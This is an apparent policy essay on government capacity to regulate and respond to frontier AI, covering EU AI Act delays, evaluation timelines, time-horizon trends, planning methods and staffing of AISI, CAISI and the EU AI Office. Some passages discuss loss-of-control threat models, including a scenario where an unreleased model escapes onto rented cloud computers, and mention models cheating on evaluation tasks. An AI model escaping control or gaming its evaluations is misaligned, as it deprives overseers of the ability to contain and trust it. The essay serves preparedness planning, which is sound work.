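On 19 November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, which include those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and member states' governments gave their final approval that month (EEAS, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The change took effect on 27 July, six days before the first of the original deadlines, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus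 Delays Key Deadlines*. The Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 did not move (SRD Rechtsanwälte, *Digital Omnibus AI*, 2026).

The EU can change a major law in eight months when a deadline is close. It needed to because the capacity to apply the existing rules was missing. The technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were late, and many countries had not yet appointed supervisors. The amending regulation also bans AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or sexual images of children. The ban applies from December 2026, only about a year after the Commission's proposal.

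### How long technical teams take

Britain launched AISI in November 2023, and AISI published its first test results, on five unnamed models, less than seven months later, in May 2024. It is fairer to count 13 months, because AISI grew out of a taskforce that the government had announced in April 2023. AISI first published results from a pre-release test in November 2024. It ran that test with its US counterpart on a version of Anthropic's Claude.

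This is considerably faster than a typical major US rule, and much faster than the frontier-model law that Britain's government promised in 2024 and has still not passed. AISI's record also qualifies Winter and Bullock's claim that building capacity takes years, because it shows that a well-funded team can produce something useful within about a year. Handling an emergency, however, would take far more than useful results on a few models.

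METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, usually needs at least one to two weeks to test a model, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Staff first connect the model to software tools and adjust the set-up on a small group of practice tasks. The model then attempts each task in a larger set six times, for about 1,000 attempts in total. In theory these should take about a day, but the equipment breaks down, some tasks need repairs, and people have to check whether the model cheated. METR also lacks the staff to test every important release, and listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the models it had not measured.

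Harder questions take longer. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic estimating how much AI was speeding up the company's research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Even then, Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report. A government team might well take longer than METR, since it may need security clearances and the agreement of other agencies before it can share its findings.

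Tests also go out of date, sometimes faster than rules. METR introduced its first set of tasks in March 2025 and replaced it with a larger one less than a year later. By May 2026 it was warning that the larger set gave unreliable results for the most capable models. But a technical team can decide on its own to replace an outdated test, while an agency that wants to replace an outdated rule usually has to begin the whole procedure again.

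### Thirteen doublings in four years

METR's figures also give a rough idea of how much the technology changes in the meantime. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) estimated that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling every 3.6 months. If this continued, a delay of *m* months would multiply the time horizon by 2^(*m*/3.6).

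| Delay | Doublings | Time horizon multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week evaluation | 0.13 | 1.1 |
| 30-day test | 0.27 | 1.2 |
| METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| EU's 16-month postponement for stand-alone high-risk systems | 4.4 | 22 |
| 18-month rule-making | 5 | 32 |
| Four-year rule-making | 13.3 | about 10,000 |

The best public models had reached about 27 hours in November 2026. By the end of a 30-day test the figure would be around 33 hours, so the tester's report would still describe something close to the latest models. After 18 months it would be 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work, and after four years roughly 280,000 hours, or about 140 years of work for one person.

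The four-year multiplier is too large to take literally, and nobody could build a test to check it. It is also very sensitive to small errors in the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data in several ways and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% each time. But a 10% change puts the four-year multiplier anywhere between about 4,500 and 29,000. With a doubling time of seven months, roughly what METR estimated in early 2025, it falls to about 120. The multiplier for a 30-day test hardly changes under any of these assumptions. In every case, a test result stays roughly current while the test is running, but rule-makers can't know what kind of model their rule will apply to.

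Equal multiplicative increases in AI time horizons also don't represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people two to 30 minutes are nearly equally difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Results on tidy test tasks may also overstate what models can do in ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents succeeded at 46% of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That suggests a time horizon of a few hours on this work, far below 27 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that the real horizon is also growing much more slowly than METR's chart implies. Still,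 the success rate on these tasks doubled in seven months, which is fast compared with how quickly legislatures act.

Time horizons don't measure danger, so a horizon 32 times longer does not make a model 32 times more likely to hurt anyone. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so results on them are weak evidence of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. They also leave out how well the developer's safeguards work, who can use the model, and how well potential victims have prepared. Risk could stay flat while the time horizon doubles several times and then jump when a model crosses a threshold, or it could fall because defenders have the same tools. A government that wants to know how a particular risk is changing has to test for that harm.

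### How rules go out of date

A rule goes out of date only if it depends on something that changes. A ban on lying to a regulator would still work after 13 doublings, but rules that identify dangerous models by their cost or size are much more likely to go out of date.

SB 1047's $100 million threshold shows how even carefully drafted rules can become outdated. Until 2027, the bill would have covered a model only if it cost more than that to train and used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the operations threshold, but the dollar threshold would have stayed in the statute, adjusted only for inflation, so the agency could not have lowered it after DeepSeek's cheap training run. Governor Gavin Newsom had already objected in his veto message that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the large ones the bill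 covered.

Thresholds based on computing power also become outdated. Better training methods let developers achieve the same capability with fewer operations, so a dangerous model can fall below the threshold. As computing gets cheaper, ordinary commercial models rise above it, and the regulator has to supervise more companies with less justification. Developers also make models more capable by letting them reason for longer when they answer, which a count of training operations doesn't measure. The thresholds remain popular because a company can calculate the number of operations before training begins, when it can't yet test the finished model's capabilities.

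When Congress created OSHA, it sped up rule-making by telling the agency to adopt existing industry standards within two years and letting it skip the normal procedure, including public comment. But the law never required OSHA to keep those standards up to date, and GAO found in 2012 that most of them had not changed since, despite decades of new machinery. A legislature in a hurry to regulate AI could easily repeat this problem by copying today's voluntary safety standards into law.

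### Rules designed to change

The simplest remedy is to put the goal in the statute and let an agency set the numbers. The AI Act does this for general-purpose models. The Commission can change the threshold of 10^25 operations without a new act, although the Parliament or the member states can object. It can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. SB 53 requires California's technology department to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, but the legislature must still pass them. Under either law, someone in government has to notice that a number no longer makes sense, so updating a definition depends on technical capacity.

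If-then rules can also save time, because lawmakers debate the response before the trigger occurs. In principle, the only remaining delay is the time it takes to run a test. But it is hard to write a trigger that will still be measurable when it matters. Suppose a law passed in early 2026 had required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. By May, METR was saying that its own measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so a company and a regulator could have argued indefinitely about whether a model had passed 40 hours. A trigger based on several tests, with an official who decides in doubtful cases, would be harder to evade but less automatic.

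A management-based rule requires a company to find its own hazards, write a plan for controlling them and follow it. The regulator checks the plan and whether the company keeps to it. American meat plants have worked under such a rule since the late 1990s. Each plant identifies the points where contamination could enter and decides how to control them. The rule doesn't specify particular machines, so it doesn't go out of date when they change. This approach suits AI well because developers know their models better than any official does. But a company can write a plan that looks impressive but does little to control hazards, and only an inspector who understands the technology will notice.

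Broad duties work similarly. American employers must keep workplaces free of recognised hazards, whatever those turn out to be. In 2009 OSHA used this duty against a large retailer after a holiday crowd crushed a worker to death, an accident that someone drafting detailed safety standards would be unlikely to anticipate. *From Turing to Tomorrow* proposes a British regulator for frontier AI that would apply similarly flexible principles.

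Lawmakers can also require an agency to review a rule regularly. Officials at the Environmental Protection Agency told GAO that the Clean Air Act's requirement to set and regularly review standards for certain pollutants had helped them, while OSHA has no such duty. But GAO found in another report that required reviews most often led to no change, and that agencies acted more often after reviews they had chosen to do. Agencies named lack of time and resources as the biggest obstacles to reviewing rules. A review requirement therefore does little unless the agency has staff to carry it out.

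A sunset clause is harder to ignore because the rule expires unless the legislature renews it. It may suit an emergency restriction based on limited evidence, since those who want to keep the restriction must present better evidence. It is riskier for a reporting duty or for the law that keeps a testing body open, because a distracted legislature could let either lapse by accident.

### What flexibility costs

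Flexibility makes it harder for companies to plan. The Commission first proposed that the EU's high-risk rules should start some months after it declared the technical standards ready, with a final date in case they never were. This was a sensible if-then approach that would have let the rules start sooner if the standards arrived early. The Parliament and the member states replaced it with fixed dates, because companies can plan for a fixed date more easily than for a future announcement. Technical capacity creates the same problem when officials use test results to decide whether to object to a release. If testers can change their tests at any time, a developer may not know which tests its model has to pass until it has finished training the model.

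The public can also lose influence when agencies issue rules without first publishing a draft. GAO analysed 123 major US rules issued this way. For 84 of them, agencies cited a statute that required or allowed them to skip the draft, dictated the rule's content or set a deadline too short for a draft. Agencies often asked for comments afterwards but did not always respond to them. Outsiders who know something the agency has missed can comment only after the rule is final. This matters more in AI than in most fields, because much of the expertise is outside government. A company that talks to the agency every week will also hear about a quick change long before the public does.

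In the United States, flexible rules have become harder to defend in court since the end of Chevron deference. Under this doctrine, which lasted forty years, judges accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if the reading was reasonable. LawAI's *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* (2024) gives the example of a law on "small electric motors". The Department of Energy applied it to motors of up to three horsepower. Manufacturers complained that anything above one horsepower was not small, but the court sided with the department because its reading was reasonable.

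The Supreme Court ended the doctrine in June 2024. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, and an agency's view counts only as far as it persuades them. LawAI expected this to be especially awkward for AI regulation, where agencies have been relying on old laws. For example, the Federal Trade Commission's power over "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" rests on wording from 1938, and a company can now more easily argue that it doesn't cover a new use of AI.

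Congress can still give an agency room to adapt, but it must do so explicitly. LawAI suggests a statute stating that the Commerce Department decides what counts as a "frontier model". A court would then ask only whether the department had stayed within the discretion Congress gave it. If the statute uses the term without saying who defines it, each update is open to a lawsuit over the term's best reading, and an update meant to take months could take years.

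## Working out which capabilities a government needs

A government has to decide what it needs to be able to do before it hires testers or drafts emergency powers. Most governments start from a list of risks ranked by likelihood and impact. Britain's list is the National Security Risk Assessment, which is classified but has a public version, the National Risk Register.

### Why a risk register misses AI

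Guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) shows that the two-year limit applied to every risk on the classified list, but the minimum likelihood of 1 in 100,000 had an exception for deliberate attacks. An attack could qualify without a probability if there was credible evidence that someone had the intent and the means, and that the country was vulnerable. Officials could also leave out a risk if there was too little evidence to assess it.

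The two-year limit now applies only to malicious risks. Since the 2023 edition, officials have assessed accidents and natural hazards over a five-year horizon, according to the Cabinet Office's *About the National Risk Register*. A terrorist's use of AI to design a pathogen would therefore be assessed over two years, and a model's accidental escape over five.

Two years is a short time to build a new capability. AISI started quickly and still needed more than a year to publish its first test results. Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023) records a similar complaint from the astronomer Lord Rees, who thought that estimating likelihood over only two years was inadequate for threats that grow every year, such as engineered pandemics and large cyberattacks. He wanted the government to plan perhaps 20 years ahead.

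The likelihood floor causes a different problem because estimates of AI risk vary so much between experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey, found that experts gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk. Its examples of catastrophe included a million deaths but also a loss of $100 billion, which is much easier to imagine. A 10% chance over five years is about 2% a year, or 2,000 times the floor, and would put AI in the same likelihood band as a future pandemic, one of the most serious risks on the register. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million a year would leave AI off the register altogether.

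Britain keeps AI out of the main register it uses to plan for emergencies by classifying AI as a chronic risk. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines acute risks as events that need an emergency response, and chronic risks as those that do their damage over many years, such as climate change and antimicrobial resistance. Officials must still consider how AI could make acute risks worse, for example by speeding up cyberattacks. When an MP asked whether the next register would include loss of control over AI, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis replied in February 2026 that the technology ministry's separate AI risk register already included it.

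The main register has a partial remedy for bad forecasts. The government builds general capabilities for consequences that many risks share, such as mass casualties, contaminated land and the loss of essential services. These capabilities are sensible and would help after an AI disaster that had any of those consequences, but they wouldn't help anyone find the copies of an escaped model.

In 2021 a House of Lords committee recommended moving away from forecasting separate risks and towards general preparedness. Sir Oliver Letwin, a former minister, told the committee that Britain was weakest at flexible responses that don't depend on guessing correctly what will happen.

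### From scenarios to a list of capabilities

Capability-based planning is one way to prepare without guessing which emergency will happen. Planners imagine many different emergencies, work out what the government would have to do in each, and favour capabilities that help in many of them. The method comes from defence, and American planners later used it for homeland security. *Building a Contingency Menu* recommends it for that purpose because terrorists adapt and rely on surprise.

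Mengesha and colleagues applied the method to AI in August 2026. For each of four kinds of threat, they chose three questions with two possible answers. They then looked for a scenario to fit each combination of answers.

| Threat | What varies between scenarios |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Whether few or many people have the AI; whether the harm is tangible; whether AI has begun to improve itself |
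| Concentration of power | Whether anyone intends the outcome; whether they are authorised to use the AI this way; whether a human approves the decisive action |
| AI and biology | Whether anyone intends the outcome; whether they are authorised; whether few or many people have the AI |
| AI and cybersecurity | Whether anyone intends the outcome; whether few or many people have the AI; whether a human approves the decisive action |

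Three questions with two possible answers each give eight combinations, so there should be 32 scenarios, although the paper gives the total as 28 in one place and 29 in another. The team aimed for variety and ignored likelihood. Where several scenarios fitted a combination, the team chose the more severe.

Choosing the questions in advance makes the team's bias easier to see, though it doesn't remove it. For example, none of the questions is about which country the computers are in, even though that could matter a great deal to a government trying to switch them off.

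Next the team listed 65 capabilities, each a function applied to a target, such as containing a deployed model. A rater takes one capability and one scenario and answers three yes-or-no questions, which the paper calls gates:

- **Applicable (A):** Does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- **Deployable (D):** Could a competent government do it in time without having prepared for it?
- **Necessary (N):** Would the response fail without it because nothing else could take its place?

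The rater also gives two scores from 1 to 3. Effectiveness (E) runs from no noticeable difference to changing the course of the crisis. Externalities (X) measures the harm that the government's own action does, from money and effort spent to damage that lasts for years or falls on people who had been in little danger. Keeping the scores separate is useful because an average would make an option that is both very effective and very harmful look mediocre. For example, shutting down every data centre in a region might stop an escaped model but also disable several hospitals.

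The answers depend on when the government acts, so the rater divides the scenario into stages. They score effectiveness, necessity and externalities at the earliest stage that meets three conditions: the need exists, a well-meaning government would know about it and agree to act, and the action could reach its target. To decide whether the government could improvise, they look at the last stage before delay would make the action less effective or more harmful.

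A government then picks a decision rule that reflects what it cares about most. Each capability's result is the share of scenarios in which it satisfies the rule. The last rule also uses the scenario's severity (S), where 3 means a threat to humanity's existence.

| Rule | A capability counts if it | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret | applies, helps at least partly and does no severe harm | A = 1, E ≥ 2, X ≤ 2 |
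| Decisive only | changes the course of the crisis and does no severe harm | E = 3, X ≤ 2 |
| Do no harm | helps at least partly and costs only money and effort | E ≥ 2, X = 1 |
| Load-bearing | helps at least partly and has no substitute | N = 1, E ≥ 2 |
| Worst-case insurance | does the same in an existential scenario | N = 1, E ≥ 2, S = 3 |

All scenarios count equally, so nobody has to estimate how likely each one is. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that this is also a kind of weighting. A far-fetched scenario influences the result as much as a plausible one, so a capability that would help only in far-fetched scenarios can still score well.

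### What the pilot found

The team ran out of time after rating 13 of the 65 capabilities, each of which received at most two ratings. The raters were members of the research team, which had also built the set of scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues rightly present the results as an illustration of the method.

The two coordination capabilities, mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked highest under nearly every rule. But under the decisive-only rule, mobilising institutions counted in only 4% of scenarios (about one in 28), while containing a deployed model counted in 32% (about nine in 28). Coordination seems to help a little in almost every scenario but rarely to be decisive. A government that built only the no-regret capabilities could be very well organised and still unable to contain a deployed model.

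Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if most rules keep producing similar rankings, governments could act before agreeing on how much risk to accept. The agreement so far is limited evidence for this, because four of the five rules set the same standard of effectiveness and so were likely to agree. The only rule with a higher standard gave a different result.

Loss-of-control scenarios were the most demanding. In some of them, the raters considered 12 of the 13 capabilities indispensable, so lacking any one of them could ruin the response. If a government has a 90% chance of getting each of the twelve right, and the chances are independent, it has only a 28% chance of getting them all right. In the earlier invented example, that is too low for capacity alone to do better than an early rule.

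The figure of 12 out of 13 is probably too high, though. The team describes the capabilities on its list as critical, so it isn't surprising that the raters found most of them critical. The raters also had to assume that every later step in the response would work, which gives detection full credit for a successful containment even in a country that can't contain anything. And people in real emergencies often find substitutes that nobody thought of beforehand.

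The raters also thought governments would struggle to improvise. They saw a gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could do without preparation in 62% of the capability-scenario pairs for loss of control, 57% for concentration of power, 38% for biology and 36% for cybersecurity. The order is believable, since governments already have institutions that deal with outbreaks and hackers, but the percentages are rough guesses, mostly about things no state has tried.

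The scenarios also lean towards fast progress. The team compared them with five British government descriptions of how AI might look in 2030. Every scenario could happen in at least two of the five, but only 14% could happen in the one with the slowest progress. A minister who expects progress to slow could therefore reasonably doubt that the "no-regret" capabilities are worth building whatever happens.

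These results are too limited to justify a budget or even a ranking of the 13 capabilities. The method is more useful as a set of questions to work through.

### Working through one scenario

Suppose a cloud company in Britain notices on a Friday evening that a new customer's rented computers are running what looks like a frontier model. An American developer confirms that the model is its own and unreleased, and that none of its staff rented the computers. This is a variant of the escape that Mengesha and colleagues describe, and Britain's current arrangements would leave several gaps.

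| Task | Who would do it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the model | The cloud company or the developer | A British law requiring frontier developers to report an escape |
| Confirm what it is | AISI | Guaranteed access to the developer's models |
| Lead the response | Probably the technology ministry | An agreed lead for each kind of AI crisis |
| Cut off the computers | The cloud company | A power for AISI to order it |
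| Find copies abroad | Foreign governments and companies | Any British power over foreign data centres |

A company would probably tell the government about the escape, as one told the EU after the break-in at Hugging Face. The government's first requirement is therefore only that the company knows whom to call and that someone answers, even outside office hours.

Deciding who leads is harder. In Britain, the ministry normally responsible for a subject leads in an emergency, with support from the COBR Directorate, the crisis unit the government formed in 2025. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) describes this arrangement as a clear line of accountability. It works well for a flood, but an escaped model might start as a problem for the technology ministry, become a police matter when it steals money, and then concern the energy ministry if it gets into the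 power grid. Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution in advance for each kind of crisis. Letwin would probably agree, since he told the Lords committee that Britain mostly had the skills it needed in a crisis but lacked the organisation to find and use them. Other witnesses disagreed and described shortages of digital and emergency-planning skills.

The most important power is the power to order a cloud company to suspend a customer's account and preserve its records. A responsible company would probably do both if asked. Legal authority matters when the company refuses, or worries that a legitimate customer will sue. The government is about to review the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, its legal framework for emergencies, and the review would be a good time to settle who can give such an order and under which law.

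The scores for this capability depend heavily on how raters interpret it. Cutting off the computers clearly applies. It could end the crisis in the first hour, when there may be only one copy, but might barely help by Monday. It can be deployed without preparation if the rater has in mind a phone call, but not if they mean a legal order. Its side effects are small if officials close one account and possibly severe if they close a whole data centre. Two sensible raters could agree on every fact and still give different scores, so Mengesha and colleagues have raters write down their interpretation and reasons before scoring.

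In the pilot's comparison of existential scenarios with less severe global catastrophes, only the existential ones required the government to contain compute, models, deployment or infrastructure. The example also casts doubt on this result, because an escaped model running on rented computers would need to be cut off long before anyone knew whether it threatened humanity. The result may well come from which scenarios happened to fill the eight combinations.

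### National exercises that could include AI

Britain already has a suitable exercise, the National Capabilities Assessment, in which officials test the government's preparedness against the worst plausible version of various emergencies. The 2026 assessment covered 23 response capabilities and was the first to have a dedicated red team, a group whose job is to challenge the findings. But the assessment is internal, so outsiders can't judge how tough the red team was.

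The assessment can find gaps only for the emergencies it covers, which come from the government's planning assumptions. Mengesha and colleagues therefore think Britain mainly lacks a good set of AI scenarios and someone to take responsibility for the work across ministries. There are two opportunities to add scenarios. The Cabinet Office is reviewing its method for assessing risks, partly so that it can consider several scenarios for each risk, and expects to make changes from 2027. In December 2025 it also tried out a system of independent panels to examine plans for the largest emergencies. The 2026 register has new entries for cyberattacks on data infrastructure and for other disruption to it, and a scenario about rented computers would fit beside them.

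A full exercise would take a lot of expert time, because rating 65 capabilities against 28 scenarios means 1,820 pairs, and up to 9,100 answers from each person who rates them all. The team also tried using language models as raters, but says someone would first have to check their ratings against those of human experts. Even a complete set of ratings wouldn't produce a budget, because raters don't record what a capability would cost to build. They also consider only what a government needs, so each country still has to find out which capabilities it already has.

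The United States tried something similar on a larger scale in the 2000s. Officials wrote 15 National Planning Scenarios and used them to work out what federal, state and local agencies should be able to do. The result was the Target Capabilities List. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Preparedness System* describes a version with 36 entries. According to the Office of Justice Programs, the planners wanted the fewest credible, serious scenarios that would still reveal a broad range of needs.

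Twelve of the 15 scenarios concerned terrorism. That was understandable a few years after the attacks of September 2001, but it skewed the list. If every scenario counts equally, a capability that helps only against terrorists can score up to 80%, while one that helps only in other disasters can score at most 20%. The choice of scenarios therefore gives terrorism four times the weight of all the other disasters combined, without anyone having to argue for it. A government that wrote its AI scenarios this month could easily give too much weight to cyberattacks in the same way, because they have been in the news all year.

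The American scenarios also went out of date. According to an official description on OODA Loop, a security news site, they might need revision as threats changed, but Mengesha and colleagues say the same set was still shaping the capabilities list long after the threats had changed. AI scenarios will probably go out of date much faster. Mengesha and colleagues would revise theirs when signposts that planners have agreed on in advance appear. This is better than waiting for a scheduled review or adding a scenario after every alarming headline, which would soon skew the set towards recent events.

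Allied governments could share the work, because scenarios based on published research contain no secret intelligence. They can exchange the scenarios freely, and each can check them against its own laws and agencies. Two of the paper's recommendations cost very little and don't depend on its ratings. A government can name the lead institution for each kind of AI crisis, and check which people at AI developers, cloud companies and allied regulators its officials already know well enough to call.

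## Staffing, funding and placing the technical body

Once a government knows which capabilities it needs, it has to find and pay people who can supply them, and decide which part of the state they should work for. This is harder than setting up an institution. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, used public documents to assess how ready 24 countries were for frontier AI risks. They found that most were fairly well organised but weaker at technical evaluation and at checking what companies do.

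### Three designs

Britain has put its experts inside a government department, the United States inside a standards agency and the EU inside the regulator.

| | AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Home** | Cabinet Office, since summer 2026 | NIST, part of the Commerce Department | European Commission |
| **Staff** | More than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of AISI's total | 145, of whom 38 work on AI safety |
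| **Yearly budget** | £66 million | $10 million, or about $15 million with a loan | Part of the Commission's budget |
| **Pay** | Up to £145,000 advertised in 2025 | Federal scales, which mostly stop below $200,000 | Commission scales |
| **Legal basis** | Ministers' decision | Commerce Department's decision | Commission decision and the AI Act |
| **Power over companies** | None | None | Can demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines |
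| **Answers to** | Ministers | Commerce Department and, informally, the White House | The Commission |
| **Influence** | Advises the prime minister and reports flaws to developers | Advises other agencies | Supplies the evidence for enforcement |

Published figures for CAISI's budget conflict. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts it at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts it at about $15 million and gives AISI almost six times as much. The difference is a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernising technology. Transformer counts half of it as this year's money, and the Associated Press leaves it out. Both ratios roughly fit AISI's budget of £66 million, or about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound. The lower figure is the better guide to how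 many people CAISI can employ, because a two-year loan is a poor way to pay for permanent posts.

AISI also has more than three times CAISI's staff, according to Transformer. Its funding per person is higher, but less than twice CAISI's.

The EU AI Office is smaller than it looks. Its safety team has well under half as many people as AISI has technical staff, and it must help enforce a law as well as understand models. But the Office has a firmer legal basis than AISI or CAISI, since the Commission can't drop its duties under the AI Act without new legislation. The Act does not, however, fix how many engineers the Commission must employ to carry them out. Ministers or officials created AISI and CAISI, and their successors could reshape either one without the legislature's approval.

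Soon after becoming Britain's prime minister in July 2026, Andy Burnham showed how easily this can happen. He broke up the technology ministry that had housed AISI and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, SC Media UK reports. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* presents the reorganisation as a way to build a stronger, more strategic centre. The Institute for Government, a think tank, called it a mistake, because three departments with wider responsibilities now have to work out who does what. The old technology ministry was also the obvious lead in an AI emergency, and the Cabinet Office now seems the most likely replacement.

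The move has probably increased AISI's already considerable influence. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee about a letter from AISI warning that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee it. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, AISI said in the letter that it had found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham has since made AI a priority for Britain's G20 presidency.

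AISI has been less attentive to Parliament. Byrne (2026), who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained in a letter of 7 September, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, that AISI had taken almost two months to respond to a request to meet. It then offered a date when MPs would be away. This may have been a scheduling problem during a reorganisation, but such habits matter because a body without a statute has few formal duties to anyone outside government.

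### Why experts are hard to hire

The top salary on the main US federal pay scale was $195,200 in 2025. OpenAI's stock awards that year averaged about $1.5 million per employee, according to The Wall Street Journal, and the most sought-after researchers could earn far more. CAISI's annual budget, including the loan, would cover average stock awards for ten OpenAI employees.

Governments have tried special pay scales. AISI's job advertisements in 2025 offered its most senior researchers £145,000, about half of which was an allowance for technical skills on top of a normal civil service salary. At the same exchange rate, that is about $190,000, slightly below the American ceiling. Higher pay therefore can't be the main reason AISI has a larger staff. The main reason is probably that it has the money for more posts and the computing power to make them interesting. Many researchers will take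 a large pay cut to do work they think is important, but fewer will do so to join an office with little equipment and a director who may soon leave.

A special pay scale can also take years to set up. In 2014 Congress let the Department of Homeland Security pay cybersecurity specialists outside the normal federal system. The department launched the scheme in November 2021, with salaries of up to $255,800, the same as the vice president's. If CAISI took as long, it would make its first hire on a special pay scale in 2033.

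Faster hiring is cheaper. An average federal appointment takes about 100 days, almost as long as METR estimates AI time horizons take to double, and a security clearance can add months. One remedy is skills-based hiring, in which specialists test candidates on the work they would do instead of screening them by degrees and years of service. Siegel Singh (2026), in *"Going Back to Cali" for AI Governance Lessons*, writes that the US Digital Service and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used such methods to recruit technologists for less than half of what private companies spend on recruiting. That comparison excludes salaries, which cost much more than recruiting.

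Siegel Singh also recommends privately funded fellowships that place researchers in government. There is no shortage of applicants. The Federation of American Scientists, where Siegel Singh works, had 3,700 for its 2026 AI safety fellowships. Most have presumably never trained a frontier model, but a testing body also needs good programmers, statisticians and biologists.

Fixed terms make the pay cut easier to accept because it is temporary. The US government's Tech Force, announced in December 2025, aims to bring in about 1,000 technologists for two years each. Secondments are also temporary. Under a 1970 law, US agencies can borrow staff from universities and some nonprofits for up to two years, with a possible two-year extension. Both approaches bring in recent knowledge, which goes out of date quickly in this field. But if everyone leaves after two years, half the team will be new each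 year, and nobody will remember why a test was designed the way it was or whom to call at a developer.

A reserve corps would bring in experts only when the government needs them. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, proposed a civilian reserve whose members would work for the government for at least 38 days a year. A reserve would suit planned work such as running exercises and designing tests. It would be less dependable in an emergency, because a reservist's employer may need them at the same time or may have caused the emergency.

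The EU is further restricted because Commission staff normally have to be citizens of a member state, which rules out most people who work at American and Chinese laboratories. The AI Office also hired its first technology specialists on temporary contracts at ordinary Commission pay, so it could not match the laboratories' salaries or offer the job security of a permanent official.

### Hiring from the laboratories

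Most people who have trained a frontier model learned to do it at a few companies. They bring knowledge that is hard to get elsewhere, but also friendships, shares and perhaps a hope of going back. An evaluator who owns shares in one developer gains if its model passes and may also gain if a rival's fails. An evaluator who expects to return to a developer may be reluctant to embarrass it. Evaluators can also be biased against a former employer, since some people leave because they distrust the company.

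US ethics rules already deal with part of this. Officials may not work on matters that affect companies whose shares they hold, and must usually stay out of matters involving a former employer for a year. These rules are a heavy burden on a small team. If a quarter of CAISI's testers had just come from one developer, that quarter could not test the models they understood best.

Staff can also come from universities, nonprofits such as METR, and the security services. In September 2025 AISI appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, as interim director (Transformer, *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*). Henry de Zoete, a technology entrepreneur and long-serving government adviser who helped to set up the institute, became director in August 2026 (UKTN, *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*, 2026). Neither came from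 a frontier laboratory. Both know how to get a minister to act, which is a large part of a director's job, but the people who run the tests need to have seen how companies build AI systems.

CAISI had a similar mix of staff in spring 2026. Its director, Chris Fall, had worked at the Energy Department and at MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, while its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, had led work on model alignment at OpenAI. A government that excluded people like Christiano would depend on the companies' own accounts of their models, and the companies have a conflict of interest too. It is better to hire such people, make them sell their shares, and have a colleague with a different background check their results. Publishing the results would also help, because rival developers would have a strong incentive to point out favouritism.

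### CAISI since 2025

The Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 on President Biden's instructions. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI and gave it a new mission. In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he criticized "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security and promised that innovators would no longer face such limits.

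The actual changes were milder. CAISI stayed in NIST and went on testing whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. But its listed tasks also included guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments. A laboratory that is supposed to measure dangers impartially should not also lobby against foreign safety laws. A month later, the president's AI Action Plan gave CAISI the lead in evaluating frontier models for national security risks. It also told federal agencies to prioritize recruiting top AI researchers, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026).

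In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI, then dropped him within days. Transformer reports that the White House removed Burns four days into the job, but Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, says he was still completing the paperwork when the department chose Chris Fall instead. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. The White House acted after realising that Burns had worked there, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*.

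Past work for a developer is a legitimate concern when someone will oversee tests of that developer's models. But a conflict-of-interest rule would apply to every company, and candidates would know about it before they accepted the job. Removing one person because they worked for a company that is out of favour looks more like politics. It also gives the next researcher who has worked at an AI lab a good reason to decline the job.

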